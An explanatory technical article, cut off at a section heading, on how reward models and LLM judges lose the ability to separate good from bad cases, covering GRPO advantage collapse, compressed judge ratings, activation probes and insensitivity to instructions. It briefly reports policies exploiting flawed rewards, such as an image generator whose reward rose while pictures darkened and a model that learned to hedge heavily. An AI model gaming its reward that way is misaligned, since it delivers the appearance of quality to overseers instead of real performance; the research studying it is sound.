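# How learned evaluators lose the ability to tell good cases from bad

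## What it means for an evaluator to tell cases apart

A learned evaluator is a trained or prompted model that scores, ranks or labels cases. A case may be a chatbot's answer, a translated sentence, a photograph or a patient's record. Developers use learned evaluators when no simple program can check quality and human judgement is too expensive or slow. The evaluators compare AI systems, pick the best of several answers, help diagnose disease and supply the reward used to train other models. All these uses depend on better cases scoring higher than worse ones. An evaluator can lose that property while its scores still look reasonable, because a high average or a confident label doesn't show whether a worse case would have scored lower.

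### Kinds of evaluator

A reward model is a network, usually a language model with an extra output layer, that assigns a response a single score. Most reward models learn from comparisons in which a person reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists two main uses for the score: choosing the best of several responses and rewarding a model during training.

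An LLM judge is a large language model instructed to rate a response, compare two responses, or check one against a rubric (a list of explicit criteria). It needs no training of its own. In medicine, LLM judges are still used mostly for evaluation. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) counted 37 studies that used judges only to evaluate, nine that built them into multi-agent systems, and three that trained a model on their scores. For language-model training generally, *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) lists judges alongside reward models as an ordinary source of reward.

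A value network predicts the future reward expected from a state, such as a position in a game or a half-written answer. The training algorithm compares this prediction with the actual reward to identify which actions did better than expected. Since the expected reward changes whenever the model choosing the actions changes, a value network has to keep learning throughout training, whereas a reward model usually learns once from a fixed set of comparisons.

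Automatic metrics score machine output, for instance by comparing a translation with its source or with a human translation, and developers use these scores to rank translation systems. Classifiers assign a label or a probability, such as the label "dog" to an image or a 30% risk of disease to a patient.

### Training on comparisons, and training against a score

The usual loss for a reward model goes back to a model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that the chance of a person preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x, y⁺ for the response the person chose and y⁻ for the one the person rejected. The loss on the pair is

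L = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

When two responses get equal scores, the loss is 0.69. It drops to 0.13 if the chosen response leads by two points and rises to 2.13 if it trails by two. Training therefore raises the score of the response the human chose relative to the other. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding a hundred points to every response would not change it, and the model's average score has no fixed meaning. Every pair must also have a winner, so the model is never trained on an example where the two scores should be equal.

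Developers can use a trained reward model to train another model, called the policy, by reinforcement learning. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Many developers add a KL penalty, which grows as the policy drifts from its starting point.

A widely used algorithm of this kind is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which does without a value network. It samples several answers to the same prompt and compares them with one another. He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, write the advantage of answer i as

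Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / (s + ε),

where μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A positive advantage makes an answer more likely, a negative one less likely. Scores of 9, 8, 8 and 7 give advantages of about 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Four scores of 9 give four zeros. Each answer's contribution to the weight change is multiplied by its advantage, so a group with equal scores contributes nothing, whether its answers are all excellent or all hopeless. A lemma in *ExTra* (2026) adds that the KL penalty, where there is one, is then the only force left on the weights.

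He and colleagues trained models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics problems, with a program marking each answer right or wrong. They found that 28–45% of training batches had collapsed in this way while the loss curves looked normal. Across 245 runs, the rate of collapse early in training accounted for 62% of the variation in final accuracy. Some of that correlation may reflect problem difficulty, which also varied between runs, because problems too hard for a model produce both groups of uniformly wrong answers and low final accuracy.

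Nearly equal scores cause a different problem. Scores of 8.01, 8, 8 and 7.99 produce practically the same advantages as 9, 8, 8 and 7, because the formula divides by the standard deviation. If the differences of a hundredth of a point are noise, the policy learns from them as strongly as it would from real differences of a whole point. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, call this an "illusory advantage". When they trained an image generator, the reward model's scores rose steadily while the pictures grew unnaturally dark. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that omitting the division by the standard deviation improved both the quality and the variety of a language model's answers when a reward model supplied the scores.

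Small differences matter outside GRPO as well. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to one policy's answers. They proved a lower bound on the training time needed to raise the reward by a given amount. The bound scales as the variance to the power −1/3, so it becomes ten times longer when the variance is a thousand times smaller. A reward model that ranks every pair correctly can therefore train a policy more slowly than one that ranks many pairs wrongly. The proofs assume exact gradients, and some also assume a simplified policy, but experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters agreed with them.

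### Measuring the ability

*Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits an evaluator's accuracy into two parts. Discriminative ability is the probability that the better of two responses gets the higher score. Specificity is the probability that two equally good responses get the same score. Both definitions can include a tolerance, so that a small enough gap counts as a tie.

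One example is the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", which has several correct answers. The reward model Skywork V1 gave Novak Djokovic, the men's singles champion, −1.3 and Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, −19.3. Farah's score was lower than the −18.8 it gave Jack Sock, who did not win. On a benchmark of such questions, with a tolerance of a tenth of the spread in scores, four well-known reward models had a discriminative ability of 93–99% but a specificity of only 35–45%. The calculation treats all wrong answers to a question as equally bad, which is doubtful, so some of the gaps it counts as errors may be real differences in quality.

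These results qualify the advice to prefer a reward model with high variance. Viswanathan and colleagues argue that variance helps the policy when it separates better answers from worse ones, but gives the policy something spurious to exploit when the answers are equally good.

How often an evaluator appears to order pairs correctly depends on how ties are counted. For an evaluator that scores answers one at a time, *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports two figures. Strict agreement is the share of pairs in which the better answer scores higher, so ties count as wrong. This is the same as discriminative ability with no tolerance. Lenient agreement counts ties as right, so the difference between the two figures is the tie rate, the share of pairs in which both answers receive the same score.

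AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen good case scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one, with ties counting half. A perfect evaluator has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Clinical papers such as *Perioperative risk scores* also call it the c-statistic.

An evaluator that gives four good answers scores of 9, 8, 8 and 7 and four bad ones 6, 5, 5 and 3 ranks every good answer above every bad one. If it instead gives the good answers 9, 9, 9 and 8 and the bad ones 9, 9, 8 and 8, the good answer scores higher in six of the sixteen good–bad pairs, ties in eight and scores lower in two.

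| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, good answers | 8.0 | 8.75 |
| Average score, bad answers | 4.75 | 8.5 |
| AUROC | 1 | 0.625 |
| Strict agreement | 100% | 37.5% |
| Lenient agreement | 100% | 87.5% |
| Tie rate, good–bad pairs | 0% | 50% |
| Specificity, no tolerance | 17% | 42% |

Both averages have risen, so a developer who watched only those would see an improvement. Lenient agreement is still fairly high. If the four good answers are equally good and the four bad ones equally bad, specificity has more than doubled, because an evaluator that gives everything the same score always scores equal answers equally. AUROC and strict agreement have both fallen, though AUROC has fallen less. Breaking ties at random also makes the loss look smaller. Girrbach and colleagues point out that a judge with 40% of pairs right, 10% wrong and half tied would reach 65% accuracy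 that way.

None of these measures concerns calibration, the match between a score and the actual frequency of an outcome. If a classifier is well calibrated, about 30% of the patients it assigns a 30% risk have the disease. *Calibration of medical diagnostic classifier scores to the probability of disease* (Chen, Sahiner and colleagues, 2016) shows that any strictly increasing transformation of the scores leaves AUROC unchanged. Halving every predicted risk would therefore make a well-calibrated classifier poorly calibrated without affecting its discrimination. Conversely, a classifier that gives every patient the population's average risk is calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.5.

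### Where a distinction can disappear

Most reward models compute a score in two steps. The network first turns the prompt and response into an embedding, a vector of numbers h. A final layer then multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) writes this score as r = ⟨u, h⟩, where u is the vector of weights. If a good and a bad response have the same embedding, they get the same score whatever the weights are, so retraining the final layer cannot separate them. The risk of this is greater when embeddings have a low effective rank, meaning that only a few dimensions carry nearly all their variation.

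The embeddings may also differ in a way that the final layer ignores. With weights (1, 0), the embeddings (2, 5) and (2, 1) both score 2. The difference is still present in the embeddings, and a different set of weights, such as (0, 1), would recover it.

Language models that state their grades in words can also lose distinctions that are present in their activations. In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, Tayebi Arasteh (2026) tested 22 models on clinical claims with four grades of supporting evidence. A simple linear estimator recovered the grade from the models' internal activations with a median AUROC of 0.718, while the grades the models stated when asked were no better than chance. The result shows that the distinction was lost somewhere after the activations, but it does not prove that the models had formed a view of the evidence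 and failed to report it, because the wording of the claims carried some of the same signal.

The last place an evaluator can lose a distinction is the scale on which it reports the score. A judge that must answer with a whole number has a probability for each possible number before it answers. Suppose it puts 60% on 8 and 40% on 9 for one answer, and 60% on 8 and 40% on 7 for another. If it reports the most likely number, both answers get 8, although their probability-weighted averages are 8.4 and 7.6. Girrbach and colleagues compute scores from these probabilities, and from the judge's activations, to avoid the ties that arise when LLM ratings cluster near the top of the scale. Capping scores can also create ties. If we add five points to each of the eight original scores in the example and cap the results at ten, the good answers all get 10 and the bad ones get 10, 10, 10 and 8, so the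 AUROC is again 0.625.

### Three situations behind a shrinking gap

In the worked example, the gap between the average scores of good and bad cases fell from 3.25 points to 0.25. A fall like this may only reflect a change of units, since dividing every score by ten shrinks the gap without changing the ranking. If the scale has stayed the same, three situations can produce it.

The evaluator may have changed because someone trained it further, edited its prompt or replaced the model behind it, so that it would now score the same answers differently.

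An evaluator can also lose this ability without changing, when it is given new kinds of cases. A policy's answers change during training and may become unlike any in the evaluator's training data. Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers must recheck the reliability of scores as the policy changes. A good result on a fixed benchmark is not enough, because the evaluator must be reliable on the answers the current policy writes, called on-policy answers.

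An evaluator may also give similar scores because the cases have become alike. If the policy has improved until even its weaker answers are good, a small gap between scores is correct, and the evaluator can still tell good answers from bad. GRPO will still learn little from these answers once their scores are equal, so training can stall even when the evaluator is working properly.

AUROC alone cannot distinguish these situations. In *Model-Based ROC Curve*, Sadatsafavi, Saha-Chaudhuri and Petkau (2021) constructed a risk model with one predictor and an AUROC of 0.740. The AUROC fell to 0.641 when they applied the model to patients with half the original spread in the predictor. It also fell to 0.641 when they restored the spread but halved the strength of the link between predictor and disease, so that the model no longer fitted. With both changes, it was 0.584.

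A medical risk model can become worse at telling high-risk patients from low-risk ones because the new patients are more alike or because the model no longer fits them. One study separated these causes by computing a second ROC curve from the predicted risks alone, which showed how the model would perform if those predictions were right for the new patients. Both curves dropped when the patients were more alike, but only the observed curve dropped when the model no longer fitted. The method needs scores that are meant as probabilities. Most reward models and LLM judges give scores on an arbitrary scale, so their developers have to keep a fixed set of cases and an old copy of the evaluator for comparison.

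## LLM ratings that crowd near the top of the scale

Developers often ask an LLM judge to rate an answer on its own, without a reference answer or a competing answer. Most judges then give most answers similar, high scores. Girrbach and colleagues measured this effect in twelve judges, including three that specialise in judging. They used 5,000 prompts from the Tülu Preference Mixture, a public dataset that pairs each prompt with a chosen and a rejected response. Each judge rated the responses on a scale of 1 to 5 and again on a scale of 1 to 10, writing a critique before each score. To see how stable the scores were, the researchers sampled ten ratings per response at a temperature of 0.7, which lets a model's output vary between runs.

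Even the most consistent judges gave their own most common score only 70–80% of the time, and Prometheus 7B and Llama 8B did so only 40–50% of the time. Ratings were also high on the ten-point scale. Chosen responses often averaged above 8, and Qwen2.5 70B and Selene 70B gave even the rejected responses an average between 7 and 8. With averages this close, a one-point change can create a tie or reverse the order.

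On the five-point scale, Llama 70B scored the chosen response higher in 50.1% of pairs (strict agreement) and at least as high in 92.6% (lenient agreement). For InternLM2.5 20B, the figures were 16.9% and 85.9%. The table splits the pairs into right, tied and wrong, and adds the accuracy each judge would reach if its ties were broken at random.

| Judge | Scale | Right | Tied | Wrong | Accuracy with coin tosses |
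|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 1–5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% | 71.4% |
| Llama 70B | 1–10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% | 74.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 1–5 | 37.1% | 51.4% | 11.5% | 62.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 1–10 | 49.8% | 27.9% | 22.3% | 63.8% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% | 51.4% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% | 51.2% |

Breaking ties at random considerably inflates these judges' accuracy. On the five-point scale, it accounts for 21 of Llama 70B's 71 percentage points and more than 34 of InternLM2.5's 51. A judge that gave every response the same score would still reach 50%. This accuracy is a fair measure for someone who must pick one of two answers, since they would also have to guess when the scores tie. But it is a poor guide to a judge's value as a source of reward in GRPO, where the policy learns nothing from tied answers.

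Some of the ties may be correct, because every pair in the dataset has a winner, chosen by GPT-4, even when the two responses are about equally good.

### Finer scores from the same judge

Girrbach and colleagues tested three ways to extract a finer score from a judge's output probabilities and activations, which can hold distinctions that are missing from its written number. None of the three methods involves sampling, so a response gets the same score every time.

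The probability-weighted rating comes from a prompt that asks for a number and nothing else. It averages the numbers on the scale, weighting each by its probability:

S = Σₖ k · p(k),

where p(k) is the probability that the next token is the number k. A simpler method asks whether the response is good and takes the probability of "yes" as the score, S = p(yes).

The remaining method is a linear probe, a small classifier that works on the judge's activations instead of its output. It takes the activation vector z from one layer, at the position where the judge is about to write its rating, and computes g(z) = ⟨w, z⟩ + b. Training adjusts w and b to reduce the loss

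log(1 + e^g(z)) − y · g(z),

where y is 1 for a good response and 0 for a bad one. The judge itself stays unchanged. The labels came either from the chosen and rejected responses in Tülu or from a shortcut that counted strong models' responses as good and weak models' responses as bad.

The next table gives average accuracy over ten benchmarks of paired responses. The researchers broke ties between written ratings at random, so the accuracies in that column are somewhat generous. The probes shown are the ones trained on Tülu, and the researchers fitted these to only three judges.

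| Judge | Written rating, 1–10 | Weighted rating | Probability of "yes" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selene 70B | 78% | 82% | 74% | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 80% | 75% | – |
| Phi-4 14B | 74% | 80% | 76% | 80% |
| Qwen3 14B | 74% | 64% | 78% | 78% |
| Qwen3 32B | 75% | 57% | 80% | – |
| Prometheus 7B | 66% | 0% | 7% | 73% |

The weighted rating gave the best results for Selene and Llama but failed badly for the Qwen models. Girrbach and colleagues attribute the failure to poorly calibrated output probabilities. Tokenisation may also have contributed, because Qwen models split numbers into single digits. A judge about to write "10" puts its probability on the token "1", so the formula would count a top mark as the lowest. Prometheus, which specialises in writing a critique followed by a score, did not follow the prompts for either the weighted rating or the yes-or-no question.

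The probability of "yes" is also compressed, with most values close to 0 or 1. It can still rank a good response above a bad one, but it tracks finer grades less well than the written ten-point rating. For Llama, its average correlation with five-point ratings by people or GPT-4 was 0.53, against 0.61 for the written rating. Probes had a similar weakness, probably because training pushes their scores towards the two extremes. For Phi-4, the probe's correlation was about 0.46, against 0.59 for the written ratings. Probes also need labelled data, and their quality varied considerably between training runs.

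In a harder test, which required a full ranking, 22 models answered 1,000 prompts and GPT-5-mini ranked the answers to each. The weighted rating raised Llama's rank correlation with GPT-5-mini's ranking from 0.30 to 0.45 and Selene's from 0.40 to 0.48. For Qwen3 14B the correlation fell from 0.40 to −0.15, but a probe on the same model reached 0.46. Probes trained on Tülu mostly did better than those trained on strong and weak models' answers, perhaps because the test prompts also came from Tülu.

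### Where the distinction was lost

For Selene, Llama and Phi-4, the weighted rating ordered more pairs correctly without any training on labels. The output probabilities therefore contained the missing information, and reducing them to one number discarded it. However, the prompt for the weighted rating also dropped the written critique, which may explain part of the improvement.

For Qwen3 14B and Prometheus, the weighted rating failed while the probe worked, which suggests that information is lost somewhere between the activations and the output. But the probe may also do better because, unlike the judge, it is trained on labelled examples of what the raters prefer.

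Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) examined this objection in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, using two newer judges, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, each with 27 billion parameters. The judges rated 1,600 news summaries for coherence, consistency with the source, fluency and relevance. Three experts had already rated the same summaries from 1 to 5. Each judge's reported score was the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one and rounded to the nearest whole number.

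The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts an activation vector into a much longer list of features, most of them zero. For each judge and criterion, they found between 42 and 87 features that were active disproportionately often on summaries the experts rated either high or low. They trained a probe on these features with 1,280 summaries and tested it on the other 320.

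Krippendorff's α measures agreement between raters. It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement and negative for systematic disagreement. The probe agreed with the experts better than the reported score did in seven of the eight combinations of judge and criterion. The exception was Gemma on consistency, where α was 0.64 for the reported score and 0.56 for the probe. On coherence, the probe raised α from 0.50 to 0.68 for Gemma and from 0.59 to 0.68 for Qwen. The gains on relevance were small enough to be noise.

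The gap between the reported scores and the probes was widest for fluency. The reported scores had an α of −0.42 for Gemma and −0.11 for Qwen, while the probes reached 0.56 and 0.60. Haldar and colleagues note that their instructions asked for text without formatting problems, but the summaries in the dataset are all in lower case. The judges may have penalized the lower case while the experts ignored it. If so, the judges could tell fluent summaries from clumsy ones but applied a different standard from the experts.

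The researchers also fitted a probe to the judge's reported output to check whether training on labels explained the gains. Agreement improved but stayed below that of the probe on activations. The remaining difference therefore reflects information missing from the reported score. The evidence is correlational, so it doesn't show that either judge uses this information when scoring. The same article or summarising system could also appear in both the training and test summaries, although simple statistics of the text predicted the expert ratings poorly.

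Reporting explains only part of the loss. On the ten benchmarks of paired responses, the best methods still ranked about a fifth of the pairs in the wrong order.

### Ratings of scientific papers

Peer review provides a test beyond chatbot answers because several people rate the same paper independently. For *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) collected over 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from the machine-learning conferences ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. Most of the evidence about weak papers comes from ICLR, because it also publishes the reviews of rejected papers. They estimated from word frequencies how much of each text came from an LLM and called a text LLM-assisted if the share exceeded 15%. They set aside the rating from one randomly chosen human review as a measure of the paper's quality, then compared the paper's remaining reviews.

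The researchers first asked whether reviewers who use LLMs favour papers written with LLMs. LLM-assisted reviews rated human-written papers 0.25 points higher than human reviews did, and LLM-assisted papers 0.63 points higher. The 0.38-point difference between those figures fell to about 0.10 when they compared reviews of the same paper, and was no longer clearly distinguishable from chance.

LLM-assisted reviews seemed to favour LLM-assisted papers mostly because they compressed the rating scale. They were lenient towards weak papers of every kind, rating those in the lowest quality band 0.4–0.5 points higher than human reviews did, and the gap disappeared as quality rose. LLM-assisted papers gained more from this leniency because they made up 6.2% of the lowest band but only 2.2% of the highest. An evaluator that compresses its scale can therefore look biased towards any group with more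 than its share of weak cases.

The compression was much stronger when no human took part. Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o review 540 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, using the conference's guidelines and no instruction to be kind or harsh. On a ten-point scale, it rated papers almost exclusively between 6 and 7, whatever their quality. It rated human-written papers 1.6 points higher on average than human reviewers did, but only 0.7 points higher among accepted papers. A nearly constant score produces this pattern because a reviewer who always gives 6.5 overrates a paper that deserves 3 by 3.5 points, but overrates one that deserves 6 by only half a point.

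Reviewers who used LLMs still rated better papers higher, but the gap between their ratings of better and worse papers was smaller than for reviewers who did not use LLMs. Their ratings matched the conference's final decision 73.8% of the time, compared with 77.7% for human reviews. It is unclear why their ratings remained informative. They may have corrected the LLM's score, asked it to be more critical, or formed their own opinion and used the LLM only to write it up. In that last case, the rating was the reviewer's own, so the result would not show that a person can correct LLM ratings that crowd near the top of the scale.

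GPT-4o was stricter when it was given a paper's existing reviews and asked to recommend a decision. It recommended accepting only 44 of 230 papers, while the conference had accepted 107, including all 44. This task was easier than rating a paper from its text alone because the reviews already contained much of the information needed to tell the papers apart.

*When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reports similar crowding when GPT-5-mini rated 1,441 papers, even though the prompt included a reference paper for every possible score. The model's average rating was 6.86, compared with 5.70 for human reviewers, and most of its ratings were between 5 and 8. It gave at least a 5, the cut-off the researchers derived from accepted papers, to 479 of 500 papers that ICLR had rejected. The cut-off was low enough that about 95% of the accepted papers in the lowest tier were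 above it, so some rejected papers would also have passed it on their human ratings.

In their comparison of prompts, telling the model to be a tough evaluator lowered the ratings without spreading them out. Without reference papers, 66% of the ratings were 8 and 31% were 6. With the instruction to be tough, 73% were 6 and only 7% were 8. Two papers drawn at random would receive the same rating 53% of the time without references and 56% of the time from the tough evaluator, compared with 38% when reference papers were provided. A wider spread helps only if the better papers receive the higher ratings, but a prompt that only lowers the average cannot be expected to restore lost distinctions.

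### How fine a scale should be

A finer scale reduces ties but doesn't always improve the ordering. When Girrbach and colleagues moved from five points to ten, Llama 70B's tie rate fell by about 15 percentage points, while its share of correct pairs rose by 11 points and its share of wrong ones by 4. InternLM2.5's tie rate fell by 35 points, but the pairs that were no longer tied were split almost equally between right and wrong. Its strict agreement, which counts ties as misses, doubled, yet its accuracy with ties broken by coin toss stayed at 51%, so the extra grades separated pairs no better than chance. The ten-point prompt in the paper's appendix describes ten grades but still asks for a whole number from 1 to 5, which may have blurred the comparison.

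Reward models use the finest scale, because their scores are continuous and two responses almost never get the same one. Viswanathan and colleagues call the resulting lack of specificity "oversensitivity" and argue for a coarser reward.

Their argument begins with a simplified reward model. Suppose that answers fall into classes of equal quality, numbered u = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and that the score is

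r = s · u + d + η,

where s is the distance between neighbouring classes, d is a constant and η is an error spread evenly between −s/2 and s/2. The scores of different classes never overlap, so the model orders every unequal pair correctly. It also gives different scores to nearly every pair of equals.

Treating small gaps as ties helps, at a price. If gaps below a fraction ε of s count as ties, then for neighbouring classes

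discriminative ability = 1 − ε²/2, and specificity = ε(2 − ε).

With ε = 0.1, discriminative ability is 99.5% but specificity is only 19%. The average of the two peaks at 5/6, when ε = 2/3. With only two classes, a single cut-off midway between them makes both measures perfect, because every answer in a class then gets the same reward.

A badly placed cut-off loses much of this benefit. If it lies a distance δ from the centre of a class, measured in units of s, it separates two equal answers from that class with probability ½ − 2δ². This probability is ½ when the cut-off passes through the centre and falls to zero at δ = ½.

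Real errors are more likely to follow a bell curve, so the classes overlap and no cut-off is perfect. If s is four times the standard deviation of the error, a midway cut-off lowers discriminative ability from 99.8% to 95.5% but raises specificity from zero to 95.6%. Viswanathan and colleagues prove, again for two classes, that this cut-off always improves the average of the two measures.

In practice nobody knows where the classes lie, so the researchers estimate them separately for each prompt. They score each answer four times with dropout, which randomly switches off a small share of the network's units (2% here). The variation between the four scores gives a standard deviation σ for each answer. If μ is the answer's score, the probability that answers i and j differ by less than a chosen margin Δ is

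P = Φ((Δ − μᵢ + μⱼ)/v) − Φ((−Δ − μᵢ + μⱼ)/v), where v = √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²)

and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The algorithm groups answers so that every pair within a group has a probability above a threshold, such as 0.8. It then ranks the groups by average score and gives their members whole-number rewards. The method requires no new training of the reward model and lengthened GRPO runs by about 15%.

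On the benchmark of questions with several correct answers, grouping raised the specificity of the reward model Skywork V1 from 42% to 53%, while its discriminative ability fell from 99% to 97%. For another reward model, GRM, specificity rose from 41% to 79%, but discriminative ability fell from 97% to 83%. A stricter measure, the share of questions on which every correct answer outscored every wrong one, fell further, from 99% to 75% for Skywork V1 and from 83% to 35% for GRM.

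The argument for accepting that cost comes from training results. In one experiment, Viswanathan and colleagues built a reward model mostly from examples of correct and incorrect instruction-following, but added some pairs in which the preferred answer merely hedged more, with words like "possibly". When hedging pairs made up 20% of the data, a policy trained on the raw scores at first followed instructions better, then hedged heavily and got worse at the task. Training on grouped rewards reduced the hedging and preserved performance.

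They also trained Llama 3.1 8B with four existing reward models, two strengths of KL penalty and three benchmarks. Grouped rewards beat raw scores by more than one standard deviation in ten of the 24 comparisons, and the other fourteen differences were within the noise. With only three runs per setting, the noise could hide large losses. In one setting with the reward model Skywork V2, average accuracy on the MATH benchmark was 33% with grouped rewards and 52% with raw scores, because one run had started answering the worked examples in its prompt instead of the question. Some of the gains also only reduced the damage from training. With GRM and a weak KL penalty, grouping raised the MATH score from 39.5% to 45.9%, still below the policy's 47.2% before training.

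Cole (2026), in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, warns against going too far the other way. Many developers reduce each criterion in a rubric to pass or fail, which hides how far an answer was from the cut-off. Cole treats the verdict as a score S compared with a cut-off τ and considers a stretch around that cut-off:

S′ = τ + D(S − τ), with D greater than zero.

The stretch keeps every score on the same side of τ, so it changes no verdict on any criterion. A third grade adds a second cut-off. Suppose an answer needs 8 to meet a criterion fully and 5 to meet it partly. A stretch of 1.5 around 8 moves a score of 5.5 down to 4.25. The answer fails under pass/fail either way, but with three grades it drops from "partly met" to "not met". Cole proves that if the scores follow a normal distribution and the cut-offs stay fixed, no stretch can go undetected with two cut-offs.

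Cole tested this on scores from one judge that graded answers to mathematics and science problems on seven criteria. Stretching each criterion in turn by a factor of 1.5 produced fourteen cases. In all fourteen, the pass/fail verdicts stayed the same while the three-grade results changed. With 1,024 samples, a statistical test given both distributions in advance would detect each change at least 96.5% of the time. A real monitor would have to estimate those distributions and would do worse.

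If a policy learns a style that raises the score on every criterion in the same proportions as a real improvement would, even continuous scores look the same in both cases. Cole constructed two score distributions that had identical grades but differed in predicted accuracy by 18 percentage points. Four searches through the outputs of ordinary training runs found no natural example.

The table shows where the advice to group continuous scores is compatible with the advice to keep more than two grades, although the two seem to conflict. It gives GRPO advantages for three invented groups of four answers. The pass mark is 8, and the three-grade version adds a cut-off at 5, with grades counted as 0, 0.5 and 1.

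| Answers and their scores | Raw scores | Pass/fail | Three grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four equally good: 9.1, 8.9, 8.8, 8.7 | 1.52, 0.17, −0.51, −1.18 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Two partly right, two wrong: 6.1, 5.9, 3.2, 3.0 | 1.07, 0.93, −0.93, −1.07 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |
| Four equally good, near the pass mark: 8.2, 8.1, 7.9, 7.8 | 1.26, 0.63, −0.63, −1.26 | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |

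Raw scores reward meaningless differences among equally good answers, as Viswanathan and colleagues predict. Pass/fail verdicts group partly right answers with wrong ones, and the middle grade separates them. In the last row, both fixed scales split four answers of equal quality because a cut-off falls between their scores. Grouping answers by the scores themselves could keep those four together, so the position of the cut-offs matters as well as their number. Viswanathan and colleagues' results support this. When they cut each prompt's scores at the median, regardless of where the classes lay, discriminative ability fell to about 67% for all four reward models.

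The two papers differ on continuous scores. Cole considers them no worse than three grades for detecting a change in a policy, except that more cut-offs are harder to keep stable, but did not test judges that produce them. Viswanathan and colleagues find them harmful as a reward. Both can be right, because a monitor compares thousands of scores, so small random errors largely average out, whereas GRPO can turn a small error within one group into a full-sized advantage. A developer could therefore store the raw scores for monitoring and train on grouped ones. It is still unclear whether a middle grade also produces a better policy, because neither paper compares policies trained on pass/fail rewards with policies trained on three-grade rewards.

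## Reward models and judges that barely respond to the question or the rubric

An evaluator's score should depend on the question as well as the answer, because a correct answer to one question can be useless as an answer to another. Some reward models give an answer nearly the same score whichever question it is paired with, and some LLM judges give the same verdict even when a criterion in the rubric changes to its opposite. Both are forms of excessive invariance, in which an evaluator's output doesn't change when the input changes in a way that matters. Ordinary benchmarks rarely reveal the problem because they compare answers to the same question.

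### Similar instructions with different correct responses

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, built a test called Contrast Instructions from pairs of instructions that look alike but need different responses. In one pair, the first instruction asks for the three primary colours in subtractive colour models (cyan, magenta and yellow), and the second asks for those in additive models (red, green and blue).

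The pairs came from four human preference datasets covering question answering, translation, summarisation and paraphrasing. The researchers embedded the instructions and kept pairs with a cosine similarity between 0.75 and 0.9, which excludes instructions that mean the same thing. For each instruction, they used the response that people had preferred.

Write r(A, a) for the score of response a under its own instruction A, and let b be the response to the similar instruction B. The test has two measures:

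- Response consistency is the share of cases in which r(A, a) > r(A, b).
- Instruction consistency is the share of cases in which r(A, a) > r(B, a).

A reward model that ignored the instruction would prefer the same response under A and B, so its response consistency would be about 50%.

Reward models based on LLaMA 7B, each trained on one of four datasets, averaged 53.6% on response consistency and 49.4% on instruction consistency. People averaged 82.8% and 81.7%, although these estimates come from three of the paper's authors voting on 100 examples. The reward models' response consistency ranged from 47.7% for summaries to 60.1% for paraphrases. They ordered 75.6% of pairs correctly on the datasets' ordinary test sets, so the problem was not visible in their usual accuracy scores.

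Instruction consistency is the weaker evidence of the two. As Modrzejewski and Radzikowski point out in *Poolwise* (2026), adding a constant to every score under one prompt does not affect the usual loss, but it can change any comparison between prompts. Suppose response a fits instruction A, response b fits instruction B, and a reward model gives the fitting response 3 points and the other 1 point. If every score under B rises by 4, response a scores 3 under A and 5 under B, even though the model still ranks the two responses correctly under both instructions. Response consistency does not have this problem, and it was also close to chance.

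Shen and colleagues tried two repairs. ConvexDA changes the training data by making five variants of each example, with words in the responses replaced by synonyms, then embedding the variants and training on one at the outer edge of the group. RewardFusion changes the scoring by averaging a response's score with the scores of very similar training examples, giving more weight to the most similar. Together they raised response consistency to 57.3% and instruction consistency to 54.1%. Neither repair trains the reward model on responses paired with the wrong instruction, which may explain why the gains were small.

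Training directly on examples in the test's format worked better, reaching 64.2% and 62.9%, though Shen and colleagues call this comparison unfair because of the shared format. Accuracy on the ordinary test sets rose by only one point, to 76.6%.

To see whether the problem affects a policy, the researchers trained one chatbot with a standard reward model and another with a reward model trained on contrast examples. They did not train chatbots with ConvexDA or RewardFusion. On questions from StackExchange, a question-and-answer site, human raters gave the second chatbot 57.8% for usefulness, compared with 50.9% for the first. Relevance was about 92% for both, and factuality hardly differed. The standard reward model's poor sensitivity to the instruction had therefore not made the first chatbot go off topic, probably because the chatbot's earlier training and the KL penalty kept it close to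 sensible answers. On MT-Bench, a test in which GPT-4 grades answers out of ten, the second chatbot averaged 3.89 on single questions, compared with 3.44 for the first, and 3.18 on longer conversations, compared with 2.39.

### Why shared prompts allow a reward model to ignore the question

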